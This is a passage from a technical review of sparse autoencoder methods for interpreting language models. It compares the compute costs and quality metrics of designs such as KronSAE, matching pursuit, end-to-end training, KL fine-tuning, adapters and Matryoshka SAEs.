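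This example uses a curve from a different language model and assumes a loss of one point, the upper bound of the claim, so it is not a measurement of KronSAE. With a loss of 0.8 points KronSAE would break even, and with 0.3 points it would save 27 percent. If "1 percent" means 1 percent of the variance explained, the largest possible loss in this example is 0.73 points, and KronSAE comes out very slightly ahead. A claim of "under 1 percent" is therefore too imprecise to show whether KronSAE saves compute at equal quality.

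### Absorption and interpretability in KronSAE

KronSAE does better on the measures of individual latents. On Qwen, it had less feature absorption than TopK at every L0 from 16 to 256. Kurochkin and colleagues attribute this partly to the heads, arguing that a specific latent such as "elephant" can't fully absorb a general one such as "starts with E" if the general latent belongs to another head. That explanation seems incomplete. Absorption is worthwhile because it saves one of the $k$ active places, and latents in different heads still compete for the same places.

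The team also compared automated interpretability scores for 3,072 latents from a TopK SAE and 3,072 from a KronSAE with $m = n = 4$. The scoring used equal numbers of passages where the latent fired and passages where it didn't. KronSAE's latents scored higher, but they also fired less often and on a smaller variety of tokens, and such latents tended to score better in both SAEs. Part of the gain may therefore come from KronSAE's latents being narrower, which makes them easier to describe.

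Another test used artificial data to check whether the dictionary reproduces known correlations between features. In the first version, KronSAE scored 0.36 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 and TopK scored 0.04. The current version, which uses a better method for matching latents to features and covers more datasets, shows a smaller gap. TopK averages 0.12, and KronSAE averages between 0.17 and 0.30 depending on its head size.

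The best head size depends on the quality measure. According to the current version, smaller heads explain more variance but give slightly less interpretable latents. Larger heads also need less compute, so they suit someone who cares mainly about interpretability, while choosing smaller heads for their lower MSE gives up much of the compute saving.

### A FLOP saving that hardly changes the step time

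Fewer FLOPs don't necessarily make training faster. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov et al., 2025) describes HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single SAE to reconstruct well at every L0 up to a maximum $K$. For each token, it adds the active latents one at a time from strongest to weakest, measures the error after each addition, and minimizes the average of these errors.

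With $K = 128$, this means 128 errors per token. Balagansky and colleagues found that calculating only about every eighth error gave the same reconstruction quality, which in theory cuts the FLOPs of the loss by a factor of eight. But even calculating none of the extra errors would shorten a training step by only about 1 percent. With 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a step took 10.05 milliseconds with all 128 errors and 9.92 milliseconds with an ordinary TopK loss in equally optimized code.

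The encoder is probably the reason, because it multiplies the activation by the weights of all 65,536 latents, while the loss involves only the 128 active ones. The same paper reports a more useful saving. One HierarchicalTopK SAE matched or beat separate TopK SAEs trained at L0 values of 32, 64 and 128, so a researcher who wants all three can train one SAE instead of three. Its automated interpretability score also stayed almost the same between L0 values of 32 and 128, while the scores of ordinary TopK SAEs fell.

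### Why a one-pass encoder makes mistakes

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that a one-layer encoder can't always recover the right feature strengths when there are more features than dimensions, even when a slower method could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

The proof relies on cases where two features occur together. Suppose that feature A, at strength 5, adds $-1$ to latent B's value before the ReLU. When A occurs alone, the ReLU correctly sets latent B to zero, but when A and B both occur at strength 5, latent B is 4 instead of 5. If A instead added a positive amount, latent B would fire when B is absent. A would therefore have to add zero, and the same would have to hold for every pair of features. That would require as many independent directions as there are features, and the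 activation doesn't have that many dimensions.

The theorem is about exactly recovering every possible combination, so we can't use it to work out how large the errors are on typical data. O'Neill and colleagues therefore tested alternatives on artificial activations with known features. One was sparse coding, which has no encoder. It finds the strengths for each activation by taking many small steps to minimize the same kind of loss used to train a ReLU SAE. Another was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an encoder with at least one extra layer between the activation and the latents.

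With 16 features in 8 dimensions, the feature strengths from sparse coding correlated over 10 percent better with the true strengths than those from the other methods. In a separate test, the team trained encoders directly on the true strengths. The MLPs overtook the ordinary encoder at about the same total compute whatever the size of their hidden layer. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, this happened at about $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs, by which point the ordinary encoder had stopped improving.

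The comparison between MLPs and ordinary encoders is more reliable than the one with sparse coding. For both MLPs and ordinary encoders, the paper's training formulas multiply the FLOPs for one example by the number of passes through the data, so the totals are too low but their ratio is right. The formula for sparse coding counts some operations for every example and others only once, which makes its position on the compute axis unreliable.

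### Deeper encoders and sparse coding on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues also trained dictionaries with 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens. They measured automated interpretability on 500 latents from each dictionary. GPT-4o both wrote the descriptions and acted as judge. The F1 score combines the share of firing examples that the judge identified with the share of its positive predictions that were correct.

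| Method | Normalized MSE | L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 | Relative FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 | 1 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 | 6 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 | about 100 |

The last column follows from the paper's formulas for processing one token after training. The sparse coding entry is based on the formula for optimizing the strengths step by step, and the L0 for sparse coding excludes strengths below 0.00001.

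Sparse coding gained little from the extra compute. Its MSE was 15 percent higher than the ordinary SAE's, with about half as many active latents. Halving L0 raises MSE by a similar amount under the joint law that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4. Sparse coding therefore seems to have reached a similar trade-off between sparsity and error, with no gain in interpretability. O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimized their implementation for this scale, so a better one might improve the results.

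The MLP encoder had lower error, fewer active latents and much higher interpretability. Its 10 percent reduction in MSE would correspond to a sevenfold compute multiplier at a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, roughly matching the sixfold increase in FLOPs. This conversion is rough because the errors here are below the floor of the GPT-4 curve. Judged by MSE alone, the MLP's gain would about offset its extra compute, but the interpretability score makes it look like a clear improvement.

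The usual objection to a powerful encoder is that it might find patterns the language model doesn't use. An MLP could, for example, detect a concept by combining several parts of the activation in a way that no later layer of the model does. The latent would be easy to describe and would score well, but it would tell us little about the model. O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations result from many layers of complex computation, so limiting the encoder to one simple layer is too restrictive. That is a fair argument against assuming that simple encoders are best, but their F1 scores don't show whether the language model uses these latents, which would have to be tested by intervening on individual latents. The team also didn't compare the MLP with a TopK SAE, a stronger baseline than the ReLU SAE in the table.

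### Matching pursuit: better reconstruction, worse latents

Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary SAEs, which find all the strengths in a single step. The algorithm starts with the activation, after subtracting an offset, and calls it the residual $r$. It finds the dictionary direction $d_i$ that points most strongly along the residual, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats:

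$$i = \arg\max_j\; d_j \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (d_i \cdot r)\,d_i$$

After $k$ steps, whatever remains is the reconstruction error. The method has no separate encoder, because the decoder's directions do both jobs.

The activation $(3, 5)$ matches the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ with strengths 3, 5 and 5.8. A TopK encoder that uses these strengths with $k = 2$ keeps 5 and 5.8 and returns $(3.48, 9.64)$, which counts part of the activation twice because the two chosen directions overlap. Training would reduce this problem, but O'Neill and colleagues proved that training can't always remove it. Matching pursuit first takes 5.8 of $(0.6, 0.8)$, which leaves a residual of $(-0.48, 0.36)$. It then adds only 0.36 of $(0, 1)$, and its squared error is 0.23, compared with 21.8 for TopK.

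Matching pursuit needs more encoder arithmetic than TopK because every step compares the residual with the whole dictionary. At $k = 32$, a straightforward implementation needs about 32 times as much, and the steps have to run one after another.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* introduced matching pursuit SAEs, motivated by evidence that language models have hierarchical and multidimensional features. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared them with other SAE designs, using about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small and training each SAE on 500 million tokens. Matching pursuit had the best variance explained and downstream loss, but its latents were less interpretable than those of the other designs, and the gap grew at higher L0. Despite its hierarchical motivation, it also handled general and specific concepts worse than TopK, with significantly worse results on feature absorption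 and on feature splitting, in which a general concept breaks up into several narrow latents.

Matching pursuit did better on downstream loss as well as variance explained, and only the measures of individual latents showed it doing worse. It used more compute per token in this comparison, so comparing the designs at equal FLOPs would be unlikely to improve its results on those measures.

Sparse probing leads to the same conclusion. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, a 2025 forum post by David Chanin, reports results on over 140 datasets. Every matching pursuit SAE scored notably worse than the traditional SAEs, whether the classifier used one latent or 16. Chanin suspected that matching pursuit was lowering reconstruction error through degenerate solutions instead of learning the language model's features better.

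Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *SynthSAEBench* on artificial activations, for which the true features are known. Matching pursuit again explained the most variance, but its latents matched the true features poorly. The team then varied the number of dimensions while keeping the number of features fixed, since features' directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap grew, the other SAEs explained less variance, as expected for a harder problem, but matching pursuit explained more, even as its latents matched the true features less well.

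The example above shows how this can happen. If $(3, 5)$ really consists of 3 units of $(1, 0)$ and 5 units of $(0, 1)$, matching pursuit attributes nearly all of the activation to $(0.6, 0.8)$, a feature that isn't present, and still has an error of less than 1 percent of the activation's squared length. When latents overlap more, matching pursuit has more opportunities to fit an activation with the wrong ones.

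These results seem to conflict with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that sparse coding, which also refines its answer over many steps, recovers true features better than an SAE, but the algorithms and the tests differ. In O'Neill and colleagues' main experiment, the dictionary had room for all 16 features, which occurred independently of one another. In *SynthSAEBench*, the SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, many of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. An encoder that searches harder for a good fit probably helps when the right latents are in the dictionary, but when most of them are missing, it can fit the input with combinations of the wrong ones. SAEs trained on language models are probably closer to the second case, since researchers generally assume that these models have more features than any SAE has latents.

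## End-to-end training and short fine-tuning: paying for downstream loss

The SAEs in the preceding comparisons learned by minimizing reconstruction error, and any fall in downstream loss was a side effect. End-to-end training instead adjusts the SAE to make the language model's predictions with the SAE spliced in match its predictions without it. This greatly lowers downstream loss at a given L0, but every training step must run the whole language model. A short fine-tune after ordinary training usually lowers downstream loss about as much with a small fraction of the extra compute. Neither approach reliably improves individual latents.

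### Training on the language model's predictions

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argued that an SAE trained on MSE may use many of its latents for patterns that hardly affect the language model's output. They dropped the MSE and minimized

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL} + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

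where KL is the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. The language model's weights stay frozen. An SAE trained this way could produce the right predictions through a different computation in the later layers, so the team also tried a version that penalizes differences between the activations there:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{KL} + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

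Here $l$ is the SAE's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ is the activation at layer $k$ after splicing.

The main experiment used ReLU SAEs with 46,080 latents on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, each trained on about 410 million tokens. These three SAEs have similar downstream losses:

| Training loss | L0 | Latents that still fire | Increase in downstream loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
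| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needs well under half as many active latents per token as the SAE trained on MSE, and the version that includes later layers also needs far fewer latents in total. At equal L0, both increased downstream loss by less than 45 percent of the increase from the SAE trained on MSE.

Some of the latents missing from SAEs trained end-to-end make fine distinctions. The SAE trained on MSE had separate latents for the word "by" in phrases such as "led by", "posted by" and "killed by", while the version trained with later layers had latents that fired on "by" or "from" in many contexts. At layer 10, Braun and colleagues found a cluster with 593 latents from the MSE-trained SAE and only 2 from the other. These latents pointed away from the direction in which the activations vary most. Yet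 replacing the activations' component in that direction with the one from another text, at every position except the first, changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01. Delisle and Tan found the same kind of mismatch, with variance concentrated where it is a poor indicator of quality.

Plain end-to-end training has serious drawbacks, however. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds learned quite different latents, a problem the other two methods largely avoided. The reconstructions were also much too short, averaging 31 percent of the length of the original activations. GPT-2 can still use them because it rescales the residual stream before each layer. The L1 penalty therefore probably does less harm to an end-to-end SAE than to one trained on MSE, which would explain part of the gap between them.

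On automated interpretability, the version with later layers scored about the same as the MSE-trained SAE at equal L0. At equal downstream loss, it scored higher in layers 2 and 6 but not significantly higher in layer 10. Its L0 was lower in those comparisons, so the gain may come from sparsity rather than from the training target itself.

### What the extra passes cost

Ordinary training needs one forward pass of the language model to produce an activation. End-to-end training needs one forward pass without the SAE, another with it, and a backward pass from the predictions to the SAE. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) puts this at four times the compute, counting the backward pass as two forward passes.

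End-to-end training also loses two savings described earlier, which come from stopping the forward pass at the SAE's layer (a factor of two in the middle of the model) and from sharing activations between SAEs. For six SAEs at the middle layer, the total compute for collecting activations rises by a factor of up to $4 \times 2 \times 6 = 48$.

The SAE's own compute doesn't increase, so total compute rises by less. The next table applies these factors to the earlier budget for a 65,536-latent SAE on Gemma-2-2B, in billions of FLOPs per token per SAE.

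| Item | MSE, one SAE | MSE, six SAEs sharing activations | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2.0 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| SAE, all dense | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 3.8 | 2.1 | 17.8 |

End-to-end training takes 4.7 times as much compute as training a single SAE on MSE, and about 8 times as much as training six that share activations. With ideal sparse kernels, the factors are about 7 and 26.

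A careful implementation could use less compute. The forward pass with the SAE can start at the SAE's layer, because nothing below it has changed. The backward pass can stop at that layer and skip the gradients for the frozen weights. At the middle layer, these changes together would roughly halve the 16 billion FLOPs.

Braun and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown on GPT-2, where they trained each SAE separately. End-to-end training took 3.3 times as long as MSE training at layer 2, 2.4 times at layer 6 and 1.9 times at layer 10. The slowdown shrinks at later layers because the gradient passes through fewer layers, and because MSE training saves less computation by stopping the forward pass at the SAE.

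End-to-end training also prevents shuffling activations, since the language model has to process each text in order. Ordinary SAE training mixes activations from many texts in every batch, which improves the result.

### A short fine-tune at the end

Karvonen, who also led the work on SAEBench, proposed training on MSE as usual and adding the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. The fine-tuning loss is

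$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}$$

Karvonen recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch and treats it as a constant when computing gradients. If the MSE is 100 and the KL divergence is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 200 and the two terms contribute 100 each, so reducing either by 1 percent lowers the loss equally. The combined loss also keeps the size of the original MSE, so a sparsity penalty tuned for ordinary training should still work, but L0 drifted somewhat in ReLU SAEs, so Karvonen adjusted the penalty slightly at each step.

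Keeping the MSE term seems to cost nothing. Training on KL divergence alone gave virtually the same validation loss but a significantly worse MSE.

The main comparison trained several TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and one with about 16,000 latents on Pythia-160M. Each was trained on 500 million tokens, either end-to-end throughout or using the KL term only in the last 5 percent. Fine-tuning typically removed 20 to 50 percent of the increase in downstream loss that remained after MSE training. The fine-tuned SAEs took about half the wall-clock time to train and matched or beat full end-to-end training on Pythia-160M and on Gemma at $k = 40$, 80 and 160. At $k = 20$ on Gemma, the fine-tuned SAE did worse and hadn't converged, so very sparse SAEs may need a longer fine-tune or a different learning rate.

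The saving is probably larger than these runs show, because their MSE phase always ran the language model to its last layer. For an SAE trained on 8 billion tokens, as in Google's first Gemma Scope release, using the KL term for the last 25 million tokens would add about 1 percent to the total compute in the table's budget.

The quality comparison warrants more caution. Both methods used the same unshuffled data, one text at a time, so neither result reflects the best current practice. At $k = 160$, an SAE trained and fine-tuned on MSE alone did about as well as the end-to-end SAE, or slightly better. This suggests that the end-to-end baseline is weak at this sparsity, though adding the KL term during fine-tuning still helped.

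Google has adopted the short fine-tune for a few of its SAEs. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues add a weight $\beta$ that sets the importance of the KL term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is Karvonen's loss, and with $\beta = 0$ it is ordinary MSE training.

### Adapting the language model instead

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the SAE alone and changed the language model around it. They used low-rank adapters, which add a small trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$:

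$$W_0 x \;\rightarrow\; W_0 x + A B x$$

$A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, so the correction has few parameters. The team trained the adapters to minimize the KL divergence between the adapted model with the SAE and the original model without it. On Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, 15 million tokens of this training removed 30 to 55 percent of the increase in downstream loss.

They also compared training times for TopK SAEs with 64 active latents. The table shows how many hours each method took to reach a given downstream loss.

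| Model and target loss | MSE training plus adapters | MSE training only | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 2.60 | 12 | 59 | 37 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 2.57 | 12 | not reached | 243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 2.73 | 9 | not reached | 96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 2.70 | 70 | not reached | 156 |

The speedup over end-to-end training ranges from 2x to 20x and depends heavily on the target. As the target gets harder, the speedup grows on Gemma but shrinks on Llama, where the end-to-end SAE eventually reached 2.67 and the adapters never did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their end-to-end SAEs may not have converged and that they didn't tune the learning rate.

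The time on Gemma stays constant at 12 hours because the team added adapters only at every tenth of the MSE run, and the first of these checkpoints evidently already had a loss of 2.57 or lower after adaptation. If so, downstream loss counted an SAE as finished when its dictionary had received only a tenth of its training.

Adapters help most when a researcher splices in several SAEs at once, which is required to trace a computation through several layers. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, adapters lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78.

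The adapters change the model that the researcher set out to explain. Chen and colleagues argue that splicing in an SAE already changes the model, and that their adapters bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original's. This supports using the spliced model as a substitute for the original, but the adapters also change the underlying model. Without the SAE, they raised Gemma-2-2B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 49.3 to 50.0, and lowered Gemma-2-9B's from 70.0 to 68.8.

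### Why the gains don't add up

Karvonen compared these methods on the same 65,000-latent SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than training adapters on all the model's layers, and much better than training them only on the layers after the SAE. Inserting a small trainable correction between the SAE and the rest of the model achieved about 60 percent of the gain from fine-tuning. Adding that correction after fine-tuning gave almost no further improvement.

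Karvonen concludes that MSE training leaves a common error that is easy to correct. Two other results also suggest this. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's own weights gave more than half the gain of a full fine-tune, even though a rank-2 change to the decoder can shift the latents' directions only within a single shared plane. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adapting just the first layer after the SAE gave 88 percent of the gain from adapting all the later layers.

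There is good evidence that a simple correction exists, but it doesn't identify the error. It also applies to only part of the gap, since 50 to 80 percent of the increase in downstream loss remains after fine-tuning. The gains from different methods can fail to add up because each method removes whatever part of the gap is removable, even if they don't all make the same correction.

In any comparison of SAE designs by downstream loss, a design that leaves less of this error gets a better score, but a fine-tune of a few million tokens might erase its lead. A claimed saving in compute would be more convincing if it remained after fine-tuning both SAEs.

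### What happens to the individual latents

Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs from the SAEBench collection for 15 million tokens and evaluated them on the suite. The results depended on the activation function. ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL, but got worse on targeted probe perturbation and on spurious correlation removal, which is an unreliable score. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, while leaving related facts unchanged.

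For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller, less consistent, and partly in the opposite direction. Scores improved on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, especially when Karvonen chose the best number of latents to zero instead of always zeroing 20. Scores fell on RAVEL and on SAEBench's unlearning test, which involves removing specific knowledge from the model. ReLU SAEs may have benefited more because they start with a higher downstream loss and have shrinkage, which fine-tuning could partly correct.

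Full end-to-end training produced SAEs with about the same downstream loss as the fine-tuned ones but notably worse results on RAVEL, feature absorption, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal. Karvonen suspects that the lack of shuffling may be the cause. When he raised the batch size from 2 texts to 32 during fine-tuning, which should reduce that problem, the scores barely changed. This is somewhat at odds with his explanation, although a full end-to-end run might respond differently.

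Braun and colleagues anticipated the objection that a measure becomes less reliable once it is the training target. They replied that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it is right to optimize for this directly. The SAEBench results weaken that reply, because SAEs that account for performance equally well can have latents of very different quality. But Karvonen also raises the possibility that end-to-end latents are closer to what the model computes with, and that current tests are biased toward neater concepts. To decide between these views, researchers would need to test whether the latents predict the effects of interventions on the model.

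Chen and colleagues ran SAEBench with adapters on all layers, which changes the activations entering the SAE. Probe accuracy rose from 0.732 to 0.760 with one latent and stayed at 0.875 with five. The automated interpretability and absorption scores each got worse by 0.005 or less. When the adapters are only on later layers, as in the tests on Gemma Scope, these scores can't change because the SAE and its inputs stay the same. Downstream loss still improved by up to 55 percent.

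### MSE, downstream loss and probing give different verdicts

None of this extra compute is worthwhile if quality is measured by MSE. An end-to-end reconstruction with 31 percent of the activation's length has a squared error of at least $(1 - 0.31)^2$, or 48 percent of the activation's squared length, even if it points in exactly the right direction. Adapters after the SAE don't change the MSE. The short fine-tune optimizes both MSE and KL divergence, so it has no evident advantage over training on the same tokens with MSE alone.

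Measured by downstream loss, the saving is too large to express easily as a compute multiplier. Braun and colleagues tried doubling the data for their MSE baseline and, separately, making its dictionary two thirds larger, but neither change noticeably improved its trade-off between L0 and downstream loss. To estimate the saving roughly, suppose that downstream loss rises with the square of MSE and that MSE follows the GPT-4 curve. At a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, MSE training would then need about 8 times the compute to remove 20 percent of the increase in downstream loss, and about 1,000 times to remove 50 percent. For anyone who needs a low downstream loss, a fine-tune that adds 1 percent to the compute is far more efficient.

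KL divergence can still fall while cross-entropy rises. In *ScopeSAE*, fine-tuning the SAE's decoder with a KL term cut KL divergence by a factor of five but raised cross-entropy from 0.20 below the original model's to 0.07 above it.

Sparse probing gives a third result, in which fine-tuning helps ReLU SAEs but gives TopK SAEs no consistent gain that would justify even a small amount of extra compute. There is strong reason to fine-tune a TopK SAE this way if it will be spliced into the model to trace its computations, but little reason if the goal is for single latents to match concepts.

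### Fine-tuning the activation function

A short fine-tune can also lower downstream loss without running the later layers. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* takes a released SAE and replaces its ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK step with a trainable function shared by all latents:

$$\phi(h) = C_{\text{out}} \max\left(0,\; \frac{P(h/C_{\text{in}})}{Q(h/C_{\text{in}})}\right)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are polynomials of degree 9 and 8, and the two $C$ terms set the scale. This adds 20 parameters. Training first fits the new function to the old one, then updates the whole SAE on MSE for about 20 million tokens, with a penalty to keep L0 at its original value. A run takes at most about 25 minutes on a consumer graphics card, though matching L0 can require up to three more runs.

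A control experiment separates the new function from the extra training. It started from a ReLU SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 122 on Pythia-160M:

| SAE | MSE (× 100) | Increase in downstream loss |
|---|---|---|
| Released ReLU SAE | 2.60 | 0.404 |
| Fine-tuned, ReLU unchanged | 2.54 | 0.358 |
| Fine-tuned, trainable function | 1.69 | 0.187 |

Most of the gain therefore comes from the trainable function. It learned a jump near zero, much like the one built into JumpReLU, and this jump counteracts shrinkage. SAEs that already had such a jump improved much less. In the paper's main results, MSE fell by 1 to 13 percent for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. A researcher starting from scratch could get most of the benefit by choosing TopK.

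Changes in MSE sometimes differ from changes in downstream loss in size, and even in direction. On GPT-2, the method lowered a ReLU SAE's MSE by 3 percent and its increase in downstream loss by 29 percent. For a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 20$ on Pythia-160M, MSE fell by just under 1 percent while the increase in downstream loss grew by 2 percent.

The paper does not claim that the latents become more interpretable. In its probing check on eight tasks, accuracy was 93.69 percent before fine-tuning and 93.71 percent after. The probes could use all 16,384 latents at once, so the result shows that the SAE kept the information needed for the tasks, not that any single latent represents a concept better.

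## Matryoshka and cosine-scored autoencoders: no gain in reconstruction, large gains in probing

Two recent designs, Matryoshka and cosine-scored SAEs, do much better than ordinary SAEs on tests of labelled concepts. But Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations slightly worse than the best ordinary designs, and cosine-scored SAEs reconstruct them about as well. Both take longer to train, so a researcher who judged them by MSE per unit of compute would reject them.

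### How nested dictionaries discourage absorption

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several SAEs of increasing size inside one another, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents form the smallest SAE. The next one consists of the first 6,144 latents, including those 2,048, and the series continues through 14,336 and 30,720 to the full 65,536. All five share one encoder and one decoder. The training loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

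$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents. Another term revives dead latents, as in TopK SAEs. The activation function is BatchTopK, which keeps the $kB$ largest strengths across a batch of $B$ tokens. L0 therefore averages $k$, but some tokens can use more latents than others.

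In the earlier absorption example, suppose most words starting with S have the activation $(1, 0)$, and "short" has $(1, 1)$. A clean dictionary has the directions $(1, 0)$ for the letter and $(0, 1)$ for the word, and both latents fire on "short". With absorption, a single latent along $(1, 1)$ reconstructs "short" just as well, and the letter latent doesn't fire.

Now suppose the SAE is a Matryoshka SAE whose smallest dictionary contains only the letter latent. This small SAE reconstructs "short" as $(1, 0)$ with the clean dictionary, a squared error of 1, and as $(0, 0)$ with absorption, a squared error of 2. The gap in the letter latent now raises the training loss because the small SAE has no latent for "short" to make up for it.

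The same thing happens in a real model. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a four-layer language model that had learned from children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the general one no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its general latent still fired on all the female words, including both names.

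Training with five nested SAEs took about 50 percent longer. Almost none of the extra time would appear in a FLOP count, because the published code adds each group's contribution to a running reconstruction and so multiplies by each decoder weight no more often than an ordinary SAE does. The extra time probably comes from splitting one large matrix multiplication into five and from moving more data through memory.

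### What Matryoshka loses and gains

The next table compares Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs of the same width on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The rows for an L0 of 40 come from Bussmann and colleagues, and those for an L0 of 100 come from *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The KL score is the fraction of the KL divergence caused by zeroing the activation that is avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead.

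| Measure | L0 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 40 | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate (lower is better) | 40 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| KL score | 100 | 0.962 | 0.960 |
| Absorption rate (lower is better) | 100 | 0.191 | 0.036 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 100 | 0.035 | 0.117 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 100 | 0.005 | 0.037 |

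Explaining two percentage points less of the variance means about 7 percent more error. On OpenAI's GPT-4 curve, lowering normalized MSE from 0.30 to 0.28 takes about 3.3 times the compute, although rounding in the two percentages alone means the true factor could be anywhere from 1.8 to 6. Matryoshka training is therefore much less efficient when judged by MSE, but it reduces absorption by nine tenths with 50 percent more training time.

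Matryoshka SAEs compare better on downstream loss than on reconstruction, but not as well as on probing. Bussmann and colleagues found that at higher L0 values the language model's cross-entropy was about the same with either SAE. They suggest that Matryoshka latents may match the model's representations better. KL divergence supports this less. In five runs of each method, Jin and colleagues found about 6 percent more divergence with Matryoshka, a small difference but larger than the variation between runs. But at layer 20 of the same model, Matryoshka had a slightly better KL score than BatchTopK.

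Researchers can trade reconstruction against absorption by changing the weights in the loss. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the larger nested SAEs more weight, downstream loss improved to the BatchTopK level, but absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse. Using three nested SAEs instead of five had a similar effect. Using ten reduced absorption slightly further but significantly worsened loss recovered and automated interpretability.

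But the trade-off isn't inevitable. Jin and colleagues reduced absorption in BatchTopK SAEs with an added penalty. For each latent, they find the one with the most similar decoder direction and penalize

$$\rho^2\left(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions and $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s strengths over the batch. If one latent fires on two tokens with strengths 3 and 4, its norm is 5. If two latents each take one of the tokens, the norms add up to 7, so sharing a concept between similar latents costs more. The penalty lowered absorption from 0.191 to 0.066 with no loss in KL score, and it added little training time because the team computed it only at every fifth step.

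Some failures also remain after Matryoshka training, so *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on it to reduce redundancy further.

### Seven designs on the same benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs to find out whether the usual reconstruction measures rank designs the same way as their other tests. They compared ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, as well as SAEs trained with P-annealing, which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B or layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

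On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most designs scored about the same, and only P-annealing and ReLU scored lower.

The designs ranked differently on the other tests. At L0 values from 40 to 200, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen and colleagues reported a margin of 30 to 40 percent on absorption and spurious correlation removal. The designs differed much less on sparse probing. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka often lost its lead.

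Other rankings also changed with the measure. P-annealing consistently had less absorption than Gated SAEs but recovered less loss. ReLU did worse than every other design on loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL and both tests that zero latents. But the widest ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the highest one-latent probing accuracy of all.

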